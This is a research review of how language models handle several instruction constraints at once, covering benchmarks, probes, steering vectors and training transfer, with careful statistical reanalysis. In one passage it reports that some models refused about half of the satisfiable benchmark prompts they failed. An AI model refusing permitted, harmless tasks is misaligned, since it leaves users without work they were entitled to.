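# Whether language models combine intermediate skills to satisfy several instruction constraints

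## The question and the three hypotheses

Instruction following is the ability of a large language model, a program trained to continue text, to carry out the task in a prompt in the way the prompt specifies. Many prompts specify several things at once, such as "Write a formal email under 50 words without the word 'meeting'", an example closely adapted from *How LLMs Follow Instructions* (Rocchetti and Ferrara, 2026). The email is the carrier task, meaning the content the user wants. The formal tone, the word limit and the forbidden word are constraints, meaning conditions the prompt places on the answer. "Under 50 words" and "under 200 words" belong to the same constraint type because they differ only in the number. Bans on "meeting" and "synergy" likewise share a type.

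Papers use different names for the carrier task and the constraint type. Heo, Heinze-Deml and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs "Know" Internally When They Follow Instructions?*, call the carrier task a "task" and the constraint type an "instruction type", whereas Rocchetti and Ferrara use "task" for the constraint type. Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering*, call a single constraint an "instruction". They separate it from the carrier task because the same constraint can apply to any number of requests. For example, a user can forbid a word in a CV or in a joke, and a model that writes good CVs may still use the forbidden word.

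How does training organise a model's ability to write a short, formal email that does not mention meetings? Researchers are considering three broad answers.

The first hypothesis is that a universal mechanism, a single internal process or signal, tracks compliance with constraints of every type. While the model generates the email, some internal quantity would indicate whether the text complies so far, and it would be the same quantity for a slangy greeting, a fiftieth word or the word "meeting". The model would still need to recognize formal English and keep count of words. Rocchetti and Ferrara explicitly distinguish such constraint-specific skills from a general state of adhering to the request, and the hypothesis concerns this general state.

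At the opposite extreme, each constraint type has its own atomic representation and shares little with the rest. The model would then run three mechanisms at the same time while writing the email. The mechanism that keeps the text short would not help it with "at most three sentences", because training would have built that ability separately.

The third hypothesis lies between these. Constraint types draw on intermediate skills, narrower than instruction following in general and broader than any one type. A running measure of length could serve word limits, character limits and sentence limits alike. An ability to hold back a likely next word could serve the ban on "meeting" and perhaps also the formal tone, since a formal email has no "hey" in it. (These groupings are guesses, for illustration. Which skills a model has, if it has any of this kind, is what the experiments try to find out.)

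Rocchetti and Ferrara, who trained classifiers on the internal states of three models for nine constraint types, favor the third hypothesis. It is also the easiest of the three to confirm by accident, because almost any partial overlap between constraint types fits it unless someone has specified beforehand which types should overlap. More than one hypothesis could also be partly true, since a model might produce its answers with separate mechanisms for each constraint type and still monitor all the types with one signal.

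### Two senses of composition

"Compositional" has two meanings in this literature, and papers switch between them. In one, the model meets a single constraint by drawing on skills that related constraints also use. Rocchetti and Ferrara use the word this way; they tested one constraint at a time and list prompts with several constraints as future work. In the other, the model meets several constraints in one answer by combining whatever helps it meet each one. Stolfo and colleagues use "compositionality" to mean that steering can push a model towards two constraints at once, and Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, uses "composition" for meeting up to twelve constraints at once.

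Either can be true without the other. Suppose a model uses one length tracker for both word limits and sentence limits, which is composition in the first sense. If the tracker can hold only one count at a time, the model will fail a prompt that sets both limits, even though it can meet either one alone. Conversely, a model could have entirely separate machinery for tone, length and forbidden words. If these pieces didn't interfere with each other, the email would meet every constraint without any shared skills. So evidence that word limits and character limits share a representation doesn't show that the model can combine a word limit with a formal tone, and a high score on prompts with many constraints doesn't show that the model's skills are shared.

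### Inside a transformer

Most of the evidence comes from inside the models, which are transformers, the standard design for language models. A transformer first cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns each one a vector, a list of numbers. In Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model that Rocchetti and Ferrara studied, the list has 4,096 entries. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, 32 in that model. Each layer computes an update and adds it to the vector. If h is the vector that enters a layer, then, leaving out some rescaling,

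h′ = h + Attention(h), and the vector that leaves is h′ + MLP(h′).

The attention step brings in information from other tokens. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) step transforms what is already at the token's own position. Because layers only add to the vector, it is a running total of everything written so far, and researchers call it the residual stream. Its value at a given layer and token is an activation. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) states as a formal proposition that the residual stream is the only channel that carries information between components across layers and positions. Any signal of compliance that passes from one layer to a later one would therefore have to travel through the residual stream.

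Attention in these models is causal, so each position receives information only from itself and earlier positions. *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) describes the same arrangement, with one stream for each token, attention over the current and earlier streams, and an MLP that acts only on the current one. In the email prompt, the activation at "50" can therefore carry the request for a formal tone but nothing about "meeting", which comes later. The end of the prompt is the first place where one vector can hold all three constraints. No word of the email exists yet, so any information there about success or failure is a prediction. By the twentieth word of the answer, an activation can also carry the word count so far.

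To find a property such as "formal" in a list of 4,096 activations, researchers usually assume that the property corresponds to a direction in the space of activations, so that moving along the direction means more or less of the property. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) treat this linear representation hypothesis as a useful approximation that holds in some settings, and they list counterexamples, including properties that lie along curved surfaces in the space. This is a limitation here because two constraint types could share a skill that the model stores in curved form, and a method that looks only for straight directions could miss it.

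A toy example with two numbers instead of 4,096 shows how researchers use a direction. Suppose the activation is h = (3, 4) and the direction for "formal" is w = (1, 0).

Multiplying the matching entries of h and w and adding the products measures the property, which gives h·w = 3 here. A linear probe is a small classifier that computes w·h + b and predicts "complied" or "violated" from the result, after researchers have fitted w and b to labelled examples. A specialist probe is trained on one constraint type and a general probe on all types pooled. If a specialist probe for word limits also predicts, better than chance, whether answers avoid a forbidden word, researchers call this transfer. Barez and colleagues warn against reading too much into accuracy. An accurate probe shows that the information can be decoded, but later layers may never use it, and the probe may be detecting something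 that only correlates with the property. One safeguard is a control task, in which researchers give the examples random labels and train a second probe on them. The gap between the two accuracies, called selectivity, indicates how much of the success comes from the activations and how much from the probe's capacity to memorise.

Nullspace projection removes the property by subtracting the part of h that lies along w. The formula is h − (h·w / ‖w‖²)w, where ‖w‖ is the length of w, and here it gives (0, 4). One subtraction is rarely enough in a real model, so researchers fit a new probe to what remains, subtract its direction too, and repeat until new probes do little better than guessing. They can then test whether a probe for a different constraint type still works on the altered activations. The following sections call that probe's loss of accuracy interdependence. If removing the word-limit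 information ruins the probe for character limits, the two probes depended on overlapping directions.

We can also strengthen the property by adding its direction to the activation, as in h + 2w = (5, 4). A steering vector is a vector that researchers add during generation to push the answer towards some property. Stolfo and colleagues build theirs from pairs of prompts, for instance a request for facts about Lionel Messi with and without the demand for valid JSON (a data format). They record the activation at the last token of each prompt, subtract the plain prompt's activation from the other, average the differences over many requests and scale the average to length one. Averaging removes what is specific to Messi and leaves the direction for JSON. For format constraints, they then add enough of this direction, at every token in one layer, to bring the activation along it to its usual level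 on prompts that contain the demand. Unlike probing, steering changes what the model does, so a success is evidence of causal influence. But Barez and colleagues point out that an added vector may affect several features at once, or produce the desired behaviour by a route the model doesn't normally take.

Some studies test whether the same neurons, the individual units inside an MLP, respond to different constraints. The results are hard to interpret because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that each responds to several apparently unrelated concepts.

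### Checking constraints by program

All of this requires labeling thousands of answers for whether they met each constraint. The standard approach comes from *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023), which introduced the benchmark IFEval. It has 541 prompts built from 25 types of constraint that a short deterministic program can check, such as numbers of words or paragraphs, required or forbidden words, JSON format, and no commas. The team attached one to three random constraints to each base request, used a language model to remove illogical combinations and vary the phrasing, and then edited the prompts by hand. Without the rephrasing, a high score might only show that a model handles one particular wording.

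For the email, a program counts the words and searches for "meeting". Even simple checks like these can make mistakes. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a prompt that requires a certain closing line. The model writes the line in bold, and a plain text comparison fails it because of the formatting marks. They therefore report a strict score and a loose one. The loose check tries eight versions of the answer, with and without the formatting marks, the first line and the last line, and accepts the answer if any version passes. It sometimes accepts an answer that breaks the instruction, since removing the first line can bring an answer that is too long under the word limit.

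The formal tone is harder to check. Zhou and colleagues left out tone instructions, such as "write with a funny tone", because the standard is unclear. *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving* (2026) similarly separates hard constraints, such as length and keywords, from soft ones, such as style and structure. For soft constraints, researchers use human labels or another model as judge. Rocchetti and Ferrara took their formal and informal texts from an existing labelled dataset. Researchers can therefore end up checking the three constraints on one short email by quite different methods, and if an experiment finds a difference between "formal" and "under 50 words", it may partly come from how the texts were labelled.

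IFEval also reports a per-constraint pass rate, which is the share of individual constraints that a model meets, and a joint pass rate, which is the share of prompts on which it meets all of them. GPT-4, in November 2023, reached 83.6% on the first and 76.9% on the second under the strict check. PaLM 2 Small, an early Google model, reached 55.8% and 43.1%. *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (2026), which uses the IFEval checker, reports that 56.4% of IFEval prompts carry one constraint, 33.1% carry two and 10.5% carry three. If every constraint had the model's average chance of success and failures were independent, the joint rates should be about 76.4% for GPT-4 and 43.6% for PaLM 2 Small. Both are within about half a point of the measured values. This agreement is weaker evidence of independence than it looks, because more than half of the prompts set only one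 constraint and so don't test how models combine constraints.

*MM-IFEval-Pro* (2026) names FollowBench, ComplexBench and IFBench as successors with more varied constraints and more complex combinations. It also describes using the checking programs to compute rewards in training, which makes it possible to train a model on some constraint types and test it on others.

### What each hypothesis predicts

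The table lists the predictions of each hypothesis. Constraint types are "related" if they plausibly need the same skill, such as word limits and character limits, and "unrelated" if they don't, such as a word limit and a formal tone. An equals sign with a letter marks a prediction shared with another hypothesis.

| Kind of evidence | Universal mechanism (U) | Atomic representations (A) | Shared intermediate skills (S) |
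|---|---|---|---|
| Joint pass rates | Fall as constraints are added (=A, =S). Failures coincide for related types (=S) and for unrelated ones | Fall as constraints are added (=U, =S). Failures are independent for related types and for unrelated ones (=S) | Fall as constraints are added (=U, =A). Failures coincide for related types (=U) and are independent for unrelated ones (=A) |
| Transfer after training | Training on one type improves related types (=S) and unrelated ones | No gain on related types, none on unrelated ones (=S) | Gain on related types (=U), none on unrelated ones (=A) |
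| Probe transfer | A probe works on related types (=S) and on unrelated ones | Chance level on related types and on unrelated ones (=S) | Above chance on related types (=U), chance level on unrelated ones (=A) |
| Information removal | Removing one type's information harms probes for related types (=S) and for unrelated ones | No harm to related types, none to unrelated ones (=S) | Harm to related types (=U), none to unrelated ones (=A) |
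| Shared neurons | The same neurons serve related types (=S) and unrelated ones | No more overlap than chance for related types or for unrelated ones (=S) | Overlap for related types (=U), only chance overlap for unrelated ones (=A) |
| Added steering vectors | Two vectors together can secure both constraints (=A, =S). One vector alone also helps related types (=S) and unrelated ones | Two vectors together can secure both (=U, =S). One vector alone helps no related type and no unrelated one (=S) | Two vectors together can secure both (=U, =A). One vector alone helps related types (=U) but not unrelated ones (=A) |

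Hypothesis S makes the same predictions as U for related constraint types and the same predictions as A for unrelated types. An experiment on three kinds of keyword constraint therefore can't distinguish U from S, and an experiment that pairs only word limits with tone can't distinguish A from S. A study needs both related and unrelated pairs to distinguish all three hypotheses. Researchers also need to decide which types count as related before seeing the results, because a grid of noisy numbers will usually contain some cluster that looks sensible afterwards.

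The entries simplify the experiments behind them. Polysemantic neurons make some overlap likely under any hypothesis, so the row on neurons refers to chance. In the top row, the prediction for U assumes that errors arise in the common process. If they arise instead in the counting or word choice that the process supervises, failures could be independent under U as well. Failures can also coincide because two constraints depend on the same feature of the answer. For example, a wrong sentence count fails every constraint that refers to the sentence count, whatever happened inside the model. Vasileva found exceptions of this kind, though failures were close to independent overall.

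Four of the six rows concern constraints one at a time, so they bear on composition in the first sense. The other two, joint pass rates and added steering vectors, involve several constraints in one answer, and for both of them the most visible prediction is the same under all three hypotheses.

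## How success falls as constraints are added

All three hypotheses predict that joint pass rates fall as constraints are added, so the useful evidence for telling them apart is which failures occur together. The largest measurement is the Constraint Saturation Evaluation, a benchmark that Vasileva published in August 2026.

A program builds each prompt from a topic and between one and twelve constraints, drawn from 36 types. Some types are familiar, such as banning a word or fixing the number of sentences. Others are closer to puzzles, such as requiring the word counts of successive sentences to read the same forwards and backwards. Each type has its own checking program, so no language model judges the answers. Vasileva kept the difficulty settings the same however many constraints a prompt had (word targets always lie between 40 and 60, for example). She also filtered out combinations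 that no text could satisfy, such as a required word that contains a forbidden letter. The filter rejects about 32% of candidate sets of four constraints and 98% of candidate sets of twelve, so the constraints in the largest sets are unusually compatible.

The benchmark covered 15 models. Eight were released in 2026: GPT-5.4 Pro, GPT-5.5, Claude 4.6 Opus, Claude 4.7 Opus, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6. The older ones were GPT-5.2, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Grok 4.1, Qwen 3 235B and three Llama models. The thresholds below may be too low for models newer than these.

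### From one constraint to twelve

Averaged over the 15 models, the per-constraint pass rate for a prompt with k constraints is close to

72.0% × 0.922^(k−1).

Each added constraint lowers the success rate by about 8% of its previous value, leaving it at about 41% with eight constraints. Vasileva fitted a formula for this decline to prompts with up to eight constraints, and it predicted the rates for nine to twelve with an average error of 0.2 percentage points. The joint pass rate, which counts only responses that meet every constraint, falls much faster, from 70.7% with one constraint to 5.7% with eight and 1.4% with twelve. GPT-5.5, the strongest model, met every constraint on at least half of the prompts with six constraints, but on fewer than half of those with seven. Twelve of the 15 models fell below half with three or fewer constraints.

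Adding constraints lowers success much more for some types of constraint than for others. Models almost always produced the right number of sentences when that was the only constraint, but only 54% of the time across prompts with any number of constraints. They avoided a forbidden word 98% of the time when that was the only constraint and 90% of the time across all prompts. To compare types that start at different levels, Vasileva divided each type's pass rate by its pass rate when it was the only constraint. On this scale, structural types (counts of words, sentences, paragraphs and so on) lose about 7.3% of their starting success with each added constraint, and lexical types, such as required and forbidden words, lose about 3.6%.

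Her explanation is that a model has to keep track of a count until the end of the answer, whereas a required word only has to appear once. In support, she finds that success falls faster on constraint types where models often come close without passing (the rank correlation is −0.58). I wouldn't rely heavily on this, because near misses arise mostly where the checker awards partial credit, as it does for 48 words out of 50. Also, success hardly falls at all on the ban on a letter, which demands attention to every word. The faster decline of the counting types fits an intermediate skill for keeping count and separate counters that all get worse for the same reason equally well.

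A model can satisfy a constraint without using the skill that the constraint appears to test. In 83.3% of its passes on the palindrome constraint, Llama 3.1 405B repeated its own sentences in reverse order, which requires no counting.

To test whether failures on different constraints tend to occur together, Vasileva computed the φ coefficient, a correlation for yes-or-no outcomes that is zero when the failures are unrelated, for 601 pairs of constraint types. She computed it within each model at a fixed number of constraints, then took the median across models. The mean over all pairs is +0.067, and 54% of pairs are within 0.05 of zero.

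The correlation (φ) is highest for pairs of constraints that depend on the same feature of the answer. It is 0.52 for a table and a bullet list, 0.50 for an acrostic and an exact sentence count, and 0.49 for two constraints on the numbers in the text. An acrostic that spells DREAM, for example, needs exactly five sentences. When Vasileva grouped constraint types by the output feature they depend on, the average size of the correlation was 0.113 within groups and 0.058 between them. Grouping by linguistic category, such as lexical or structural, made no significant difference.

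She concludes that failures on different constraints are nearly independent, so the rate of satisfying all constraints together is roughly the product of the per-constraint rates. If so, choosing compatible constraints cannot prevent this rate from falling sharply, and only better performance on each constraint will help.

### Checking the claim of independence

The main figures don't fit this conclusion. At eight constraints, the average per-constraint success rate is 40.7%. If failures were independent, a model with that rate would meet all eight constraints about 0.08% of the time (0.407^8). The measured rate for meeting all eight is 5.7%, about 75 times higher.

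Part of the gap comes from averaging over unequal models. Suppose one model meets each constraint with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.1, and that failures are independent in both. On prompts with four constraints, the first meets all four 66% of the time and the second almost never, so the average joint rate is 33%. But the average per-constraint rate is 0.5, and 0.5^4 is only 6%. Someone who saw only the averages would wrongly infer that failures within each model are strongly dependent.

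Vasileva's rates for individual models allow the same correction. At eight constraints, these rates range from 12.1% for DeepSeek V4 Pro to 80.2% for GPT-5.5. Raising each model's rate to the eighth power and averaging the results gives 1.5%, of which GPT-5.5 contributes 1.1 points. This is much closer to 5.7%, but still only about a quarter of it.

The rest of the excess is visible in single models, where pooling can't be the cause. GPT-5.5 met all constraints on at least half of the prompts with six. Its per-constraint rate there was 85.8%, which predicts 40% under independence. Claude 4.7 Opus managed at least half at five constraints, against a prediction of 33%. Differences in difficulty between constraint types don't explain this. When a program draws types at random, easy sets and hard sets balance out, and the expected joint rate stays at or slightly below the average rate raised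 to the power k. (The compatibility filter disturbs this balance, though it's hard to say by how much.)

So failures do coincide, and even a correlation of 0.067 matters because eight constraints form 28 pairs. A beta-binomial model assumes that each prompt has its own success rate and that constraints are independent once that rate is fixed. With an average rate of 0.407 and a correlation of 0.067 between every pair, the chance of meeting all eight constraints is 0.48%, six times the figure if constraints were fully independent. Applying the same correlation to each of the 15 language models separately and then averaging gives about 2.7%.

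The remainder probably comes from models whose failures coincide far more than the median. Vasileva asked models to wrap their answers in tags, but Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in only 47% of responses. When the tags are missing, the checker scores the whole response, including the reasoning, and many constraints fail together. If Gemini's joint rate at eight constraints were close to its per-constraint rate of 30.2%, it alone would add about two points to the average. Refusals have a similar effect because they break most constraints at once, and GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 Pro refused about half of the satisfiable prompts they failed. Failures that coincide for either reason are not evidence of a shared skill or a universal mechanism for compliance.

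Vasileva also reports synergy, defined as the joint rate minus the product of the constraints' own pass rates. It falls from +26.4 points at one constraint to +1.0 at twelve. But with one constraint, the joint rate and the per-constraint rate are the same, so synergy would be zero if the baseline came from one-constraint prompts. Subtracting 26.4 points from the 70.7% joint rate at one constraint gives a baseline of 44.3%, close to the 42.8% average pass rate over prompts of all sizes. The baseline therefore seems to pool all constraint counts, although Vasileva doesn't specify this. Most of the synergy at low counts would then be the ordinary difference in pass rates between prompts with few constraints and prompts with many. Vasileva calls it a base-rate artefact.

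Whether the joint rate and the prediction converge at the other end depends on whether the gap is measured as a difference or a ratio. A joint rate of 1.4% is only about one percentage point above the predicted 0.4%, but it is more than three times as large.

The claim that accumulation, not interference, drives the collapse has a further problem, which is that accumulation accounts for the smaller part of GPT-5.5's predicted loss. GPT-5.5 meets a lone constraint 98.4% of the time. At that rate, it would meet eight independent constraints together 88% of the time (0.984^8). In prompts with eight constraints, however, its per-constraint rate is 80.2%, which lowers the prediction to 17% (0.802^8). Most of the predicted loss therefore comes from each constraint becoming harder to meet when the others are present, which is a diffuse kind of interference even if no particular pair is responsible.

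### Two smaller benchmarks

*When Instructions Multiply* (Harada, Yamazaki et al., 2025) separates these effects more cleanly. Its ManyIFEval benchmark takes 216 carrier tasks from IFEval and adds one to ten compatible constraints to each, drawn from 15 types. StyleMBPP adds up to six coding-style rules to each of 500 short programming problems. The carrier task stays the same as constraints are added, so a change in difficulty can't come from a change of topic. The models tested are older than Vasileva's.

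The published rates make it easy to test independence one model at a time. The table gives results for ManyIFEval prompts with ten constraints.

| Model | Per-constraint pass rate | Joint rate if failures were independent | Measured joint rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini (high reasoning effort) | 98% | 82% | 78% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 93% | 48% | 48% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 92% | 43% | 39% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 92% | 43% | 38% |
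| GPT-4o | 85% | 20% | 21% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 75% | 6% | 2% |

The predictions are within about five points of the measurements, without the general excess seen in Vasileva's data. This may be because Harada and colleagues removed the constraint types that tended to conflict and those that models rarely satisfied when given alone. Their benchmark also does not require answer tags, which models could omit.

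Harada and colleagues ran a stricter version of this test, with a separate pass rate for each constraint type. When they measured those rates in prompts with the same number of constraints, the product of the rates differed from the rate of satisfying every constraint by an average of 0.02 at ten constraints. When they measured each type alone, the average error was 0.34. So failures are close to independent for a given number of constraints, but the probability of each failure depends on that number. A long list can make a model much more likely to fail each constraint even if the failures remain independent of each other.

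A logistic regression that uses only the number of constraints predicted the joint success rate at ten constraints with an average error of 0.02, and adding the identities of the constraints did not change that error. About 500 samples were enough for stable estimates on ManyIFEval and about 300 on StyleMBPP. When the regression had to extrapolate to ten constraints, its average error was 0.03 after training on up to nine constraints and 0.15 after training on up to five.

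These are averages over many combinations, though, and they can hide a severe conflict in one of them. StyleMBPP seems to contain an example. Gemini 1.5 Pro kept lines within 79 characters 99% of the time when that was the only rule, but only 20% of the time when it appeared with the other five. Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 97% to 2%. The cause may be the rule requiring the MIT License notice, a block of legal text that models may reproduce in long lines. If this guess is right, the conflict comes from the license text and not from any skill. The product of the six rates still predicts the joint rate to within 0.01, because one factor is already near zero for some models.

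### Plans, corrections and retries

Vasileva tested whether models fail long lists of constraints because they approach them in a disorganised way. Claude 4.7 Opus, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro were told to plan before writing, and their results were compared with a control that had the same output budget. Planning had no consistent effect. GPT-5.5 did slightly worse with a plan, as its success rate fell below half at seven constraints instead of eight. Increasing the output budget had a larger effect, raising DeepSeek's threshold from three constraints to five without a plan.

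Having the model check and revise its own answer in a second pass raised the joint rate by 11.5 points for DeepSeek and 3.7 for GPT-5.5 but did not change it for Claude 4.7 Opus.

Retries helped more, but less than they would have if the attempts were independent. Vasileva drew five answers to each prompt from GPT-5.2, Claude 4.6 Opus and Llama 4 Maverick and counted a prompt as passed if any answer met every constraint. If each attempt succeeded independently with probability 0.3, the chance of at least one success would be 1 − 0.7^5, or 83%, a gain of 53 points. The largest gains she observed were 22 to 24 points, about two-fifths of that. The answers almost always differed in wording, but models tended to fail the same prompts again. Constraints within an answer could still fail independently of one another. If a model can't hit an exact character count, every attempt at a prompt that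 requires one will fail, whether or not the answer meets the other constraints.

The results for reasoning models make the null result on planning look less general. In ManyIFEval, raising o3-mini's reasoning effort from low to high increased its joint rate at ten constraints from 53% to 78%. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before answering, reached 38%, against 19% for the non-reasoning DeepSeek-V3. R1's reasoning traces cover the constraints one by one. This reasoning includes checking and revision as well as planning. Some of the models in Vasileva's planning test already reason before they answer, so an extra instruction to plan may have added little.

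### Interactions between particular constraints

In *Deconstructing Instruction-Following*, Purpura, Wang and colleagues (2026) report much stronger interactions than Vasileva does. They built MOSAIC, a benchmark of 4,000 prompts for business writing such as marketing emails and product reviews. Each prompt has one to 20 constraints from a pool of 21. Programs check the constraints on format and wording, and GPT-4o-mini judges the semantic ones, such as keeping to a given tone. The team tested seven models and correlated the outcomes for each pair of constraints.

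Several correlations between constraints are large. Asking for easy reading (a score of 70 to 80 on a standard readability formula) conflicts with asking for given keywords, because the formula penalises long words and some of the keywords are long. The correlation is −0.28 for Llama 3.3 70B and −0.32 for Mixtral. Short paragraphs and a short body correlate positively, at 0.78 for Qwen3 8B, and both depend on how the model divides its text.

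The positive correlations need some caution because Purpura and colleagues describe no correction for the number of constraints in the prompt. Pooling prompts with different numbers of constraints can create a correlation even when failures are independent within each group. Suppose a model meets each of two constraints 90% of the time in prompts with few constraints and 50% of the time in prompts with many, and that failures are independent in both groups. If half the prompts have few constraints, the pooled outcomes correlate at 0.19, just below the team's 0.2 cut-off for reporting a pair.

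Some constraints also fail too rarely for a correlation to mean much. For DeepSeek-R1 8B, "clear purpose" and "unambiguous language" correlate at 0.87, but the model met both more than 99.8% of the time. With about 2,000 answers per constraint, that correlation must depend on a handful of failures, and the same judge scored both constraints. The negative correlations are more convincing because mixing short and long prompts would raise correlations.

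The interactions also vary between models. Putting a special token at the start and answering in JSON correlate at −0.53 for Qwen3 8B and +0.63 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Vasileva's median across models would show little or no correlation for such a pair, which may be one reason why only one pair in her data has a correlation below −0.05. The two studies therefore disagree partly because hers measures interactions across models in general, while the other measures them within a particular model.

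*Bridging Auxiliary Constraints to Resolve Instruction Following in Large Reasoning Models* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) treats influences between constraints as directed, so A can affect B differently from how B affects A. Constraint A enhances constraint B if B does better among answers that satisfy A than among answers in general, and interferes with B if it does worse. The paper uses 11 sampled answers to estimate a weight for each direction, defined as the relative drop in B's expected score when A is satisfied. When two constraints seem to conflict or seem unrelated, a model writes an extra constraint, called a "bridge", that helps with both. For an answer that must be comprehensive but under 200 words, the bridge might be to use sections with bullet points for the key details.

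For constraints that an answer either passes or fails, this weight is the same in both directions, because it equals 1 − P(A and B) / (P(A) × P(B)). The two directions can differ only with graded scores, such as a rating of how detailed an explanation is. Eleven answers is also a very small sample. For two unrelated constraints that are each met about half the time, chance alone typically moves the estimated weight by about 0.28, close to the 0.3 threshold at which the method labels a pair as interfering.

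Zhao and colleagues report 39% fewer violations than with ordinary prompting. That is useful if it holds up, but it doesn't show that the map of influences is correct. The method adds bridges for unconnected pairs as well as conflicting ones, and more explicit advice might help even if the estimated relationships are wrong.

Constraints can also interfere with the carrier task. *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving* measures this with a metric called SustainScore. The researchers start from a problem that a model has solved, find a property that its successful answer already had, and add that property to the prompt as a constraint. The old answer would satisfy the new prompt, so the constraint is self-evident and should cost nothing. Models nevertheless solved fewer of the problems once the constraint was there. (Some loss is to be expected on any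 second attempt at problems selected for an earlier success, unless the model's output is deterministic, so the fair comparison is with a repeat of the original prompt.)

Harada and colleagues found no comparable drop in correctness in StyleMBPP, where the share of programs that passed their tests stayed fairly stable as more style rules were added. But the SustainScore result covers only problems the model had already solved, while the StyleMBPP result covers the whole set. The SustainScore result also shows why a joint pass rate can understate how much constraints hurt performance, since an answer may meet every constraint and still be wrong.

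### What independent failures imply about shared skills

Two types of constraint can depend on the same skill even if their failures are nearly independent. Failures will be clearly correlated only if the shared skill itself fails often enough. Suppose two constraints both depend on a skill that works 99% of the time, and each also needs a separate step that works 70% of the time. A model will meet each constraint about 69% of the time, and the correlation between failures will be only 0.02. If the shared skill instead works 80% of the time and the separate steps 87%, the model will still meet each constraint about 70% of the time, but the correlation will be 0.57, even though the constraints share just as much as before.

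Unequal difficulty also hides sharing. If a model meets one constraint 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, φ can't exceed 0.11, even if every answer that meets the hard constraint also meets the easy one. Vasileva's constraint types range from near-certain success to near-certain failure, so many of her pairs have a low maximum φ, and the mean of 0.067 should be judged against that limit.

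Correlated failures don't reliably indicate a shared skill either, because constraints that depend on the same feature of the answer can fail together without one. To detect a shared skill from failures, researchers would need to test constraints that require the same skill but depend on different features of the answer.

Vasileva's structural types come closest to testing for a shared counting skill. They include exact numbers of words, characters, lines and sentences, which all seem to require counting, yet the average correlation between pairs of structural types is only 0.039. This is some evidence against a single counting skill that works on some prompts and fails on others. But a reliable skill, or one whose errors are small and affect each count differently, could also produce a low correlation. Models also fail exact character counts almost every time, so those results vary too little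 to correlate much with anything else.

The evidence is a little more informative about the universal mechanism. Except in refusals and formatting errors, unrelated constraints mostly don't fail together, which counts against a shared process that often breaks down on particular prompts. But this doesn't rule out a signal that only tracks compliance, either before the answer begins or during it (see "What the probes are reading, and when"), because such a signal need not cause any failures.

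## Training on some constraints and testing on others

Training experiments could distinguish the three hypotheses, because only the hypothesis of shared intermediate skills predicts improvement on related constraint types but not on unrelated ones. Most of these experiments train on many constraint types at once and test on many others, which mixes related types with unrelated ones.

### Scores on unseen constraint types

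*Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) introduces IFBench, a benchmark with 58 constraint types that are not among IFEval's 25. It has 300 prompts with one or two constraints each. One type requires two statements for every question, another requires brackets nested five levels deep, and a third allows only words whose length is a prime number. A program checks each type. The team wrote another 29 types for training, called IFTrain.

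Models did much worse on the new types. Tülu 3 8B, a small open model, scored 81.1% on IFEval and 25.5% on IFBench before the training described below. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, among the leading models at the time, scored below 50% on IFBench. Pyatkin and colleagues conclude that most models overfit to IFEval's types. The gap alone doesn't establish overfitting, because the team also picked the new types for difficulty. A model with no special training for IFEval would probably still do worse when asked for prime-length words than when asked to avoid commas.

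The change in the IFBench score after training is better evidence. For each training prompt, the model wrote 16 answers, a program scored each by the constraints it met, and the training algorithm (GRPO) made the higher-scoring answers more likely. The prompts used 29 constraint types from IFTrain and 25 from IFEval. Tülu's score rose to 92.2% on IFEval and to 44.6% on IFBench, so practice on some constraint types helps with others.

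The table gives the IFBench gain for each of four groups of constraint types. The last column comes from comparing the published lists of training and test types, and a stricter reader might count fewer of them as closely related.

| IFBench group | Before | After | Gain in points | Types with a close relative in IFTrain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 7.0% | 48.1% | 41.1 | about 6 of 13 |
| Format | 35.2% | 64.3% | 29.1 | none obvious among 14 |
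| Sentence | 13.3% | 36.7% | 23.4 | 1 of 3 |
| Count | 45.3% | 53.1% | 7.8 | about 1 of 9 |

The small gain in the last row is some evidence against one general counting skill. The same training raised the score on IFEval's length constraints from 68.6% to 89.3%, but raised the score on the unseen counting types by only eight points. However, several of these unseen types require a minimum number of pronouns, conjunctions or names, so they test the model's ability to recognise such words at least as much as its ability to count.

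### Overlap between training and test

Some of the unseen types are hardly new. The lists for training and testing both include a constraint that puts a keyword in the n-th sentence as its m-th word. IFTrain asks for one palindrome and IFBench for ten. IFTrain asks the model to copy the text between two character positions, and IFBench asks for the text between two word positions. The group with the most close relatives, "words", also gained the most. The format group gained 29 points without any obvious relatives, though, so near copies in IFTrain can't explain the whole effect. (IFEval's own formatting types were in the training data and may have helped.)

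Overlap between training and test values matters even within one type of constraint. Pyatkin and colleagues trained on limits of 20 to 40 sentences and tested on limits of 1 to 20, with similar changes to the other types. IFEval scores were consistently lower than after training on the test range. Training on a wider range that included the test values worked as well as training on the test range, or better. If the model had learned to track length for any limit, that skill should have carried over from one range to the other. However, many ordinary answers have fewer than 20 sentences anyway, so an upper limit of 30 may give the model little to learn from.

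Pyatkin and colleagues found that training on a wider variety of constraints improved performance on unseen ones. Two earlier studies isolated this effect with artificial symbol-manipulation tasks. *Instruction Diversity Drives Generalization To Unseen Tasks* (2024) reports that models generalised to new instructions only after training on a large and diverse set, and that adding instructions helped more than adding examples of each. *Only-IF* (2024) found that diversity also helped with string rewriting when the amount of data was fixed. Diversity could help by teaching a general procedure, but it also makes the training set more likely to contain an instruction similar to the one being tested.

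### A general habit of putting constraints first

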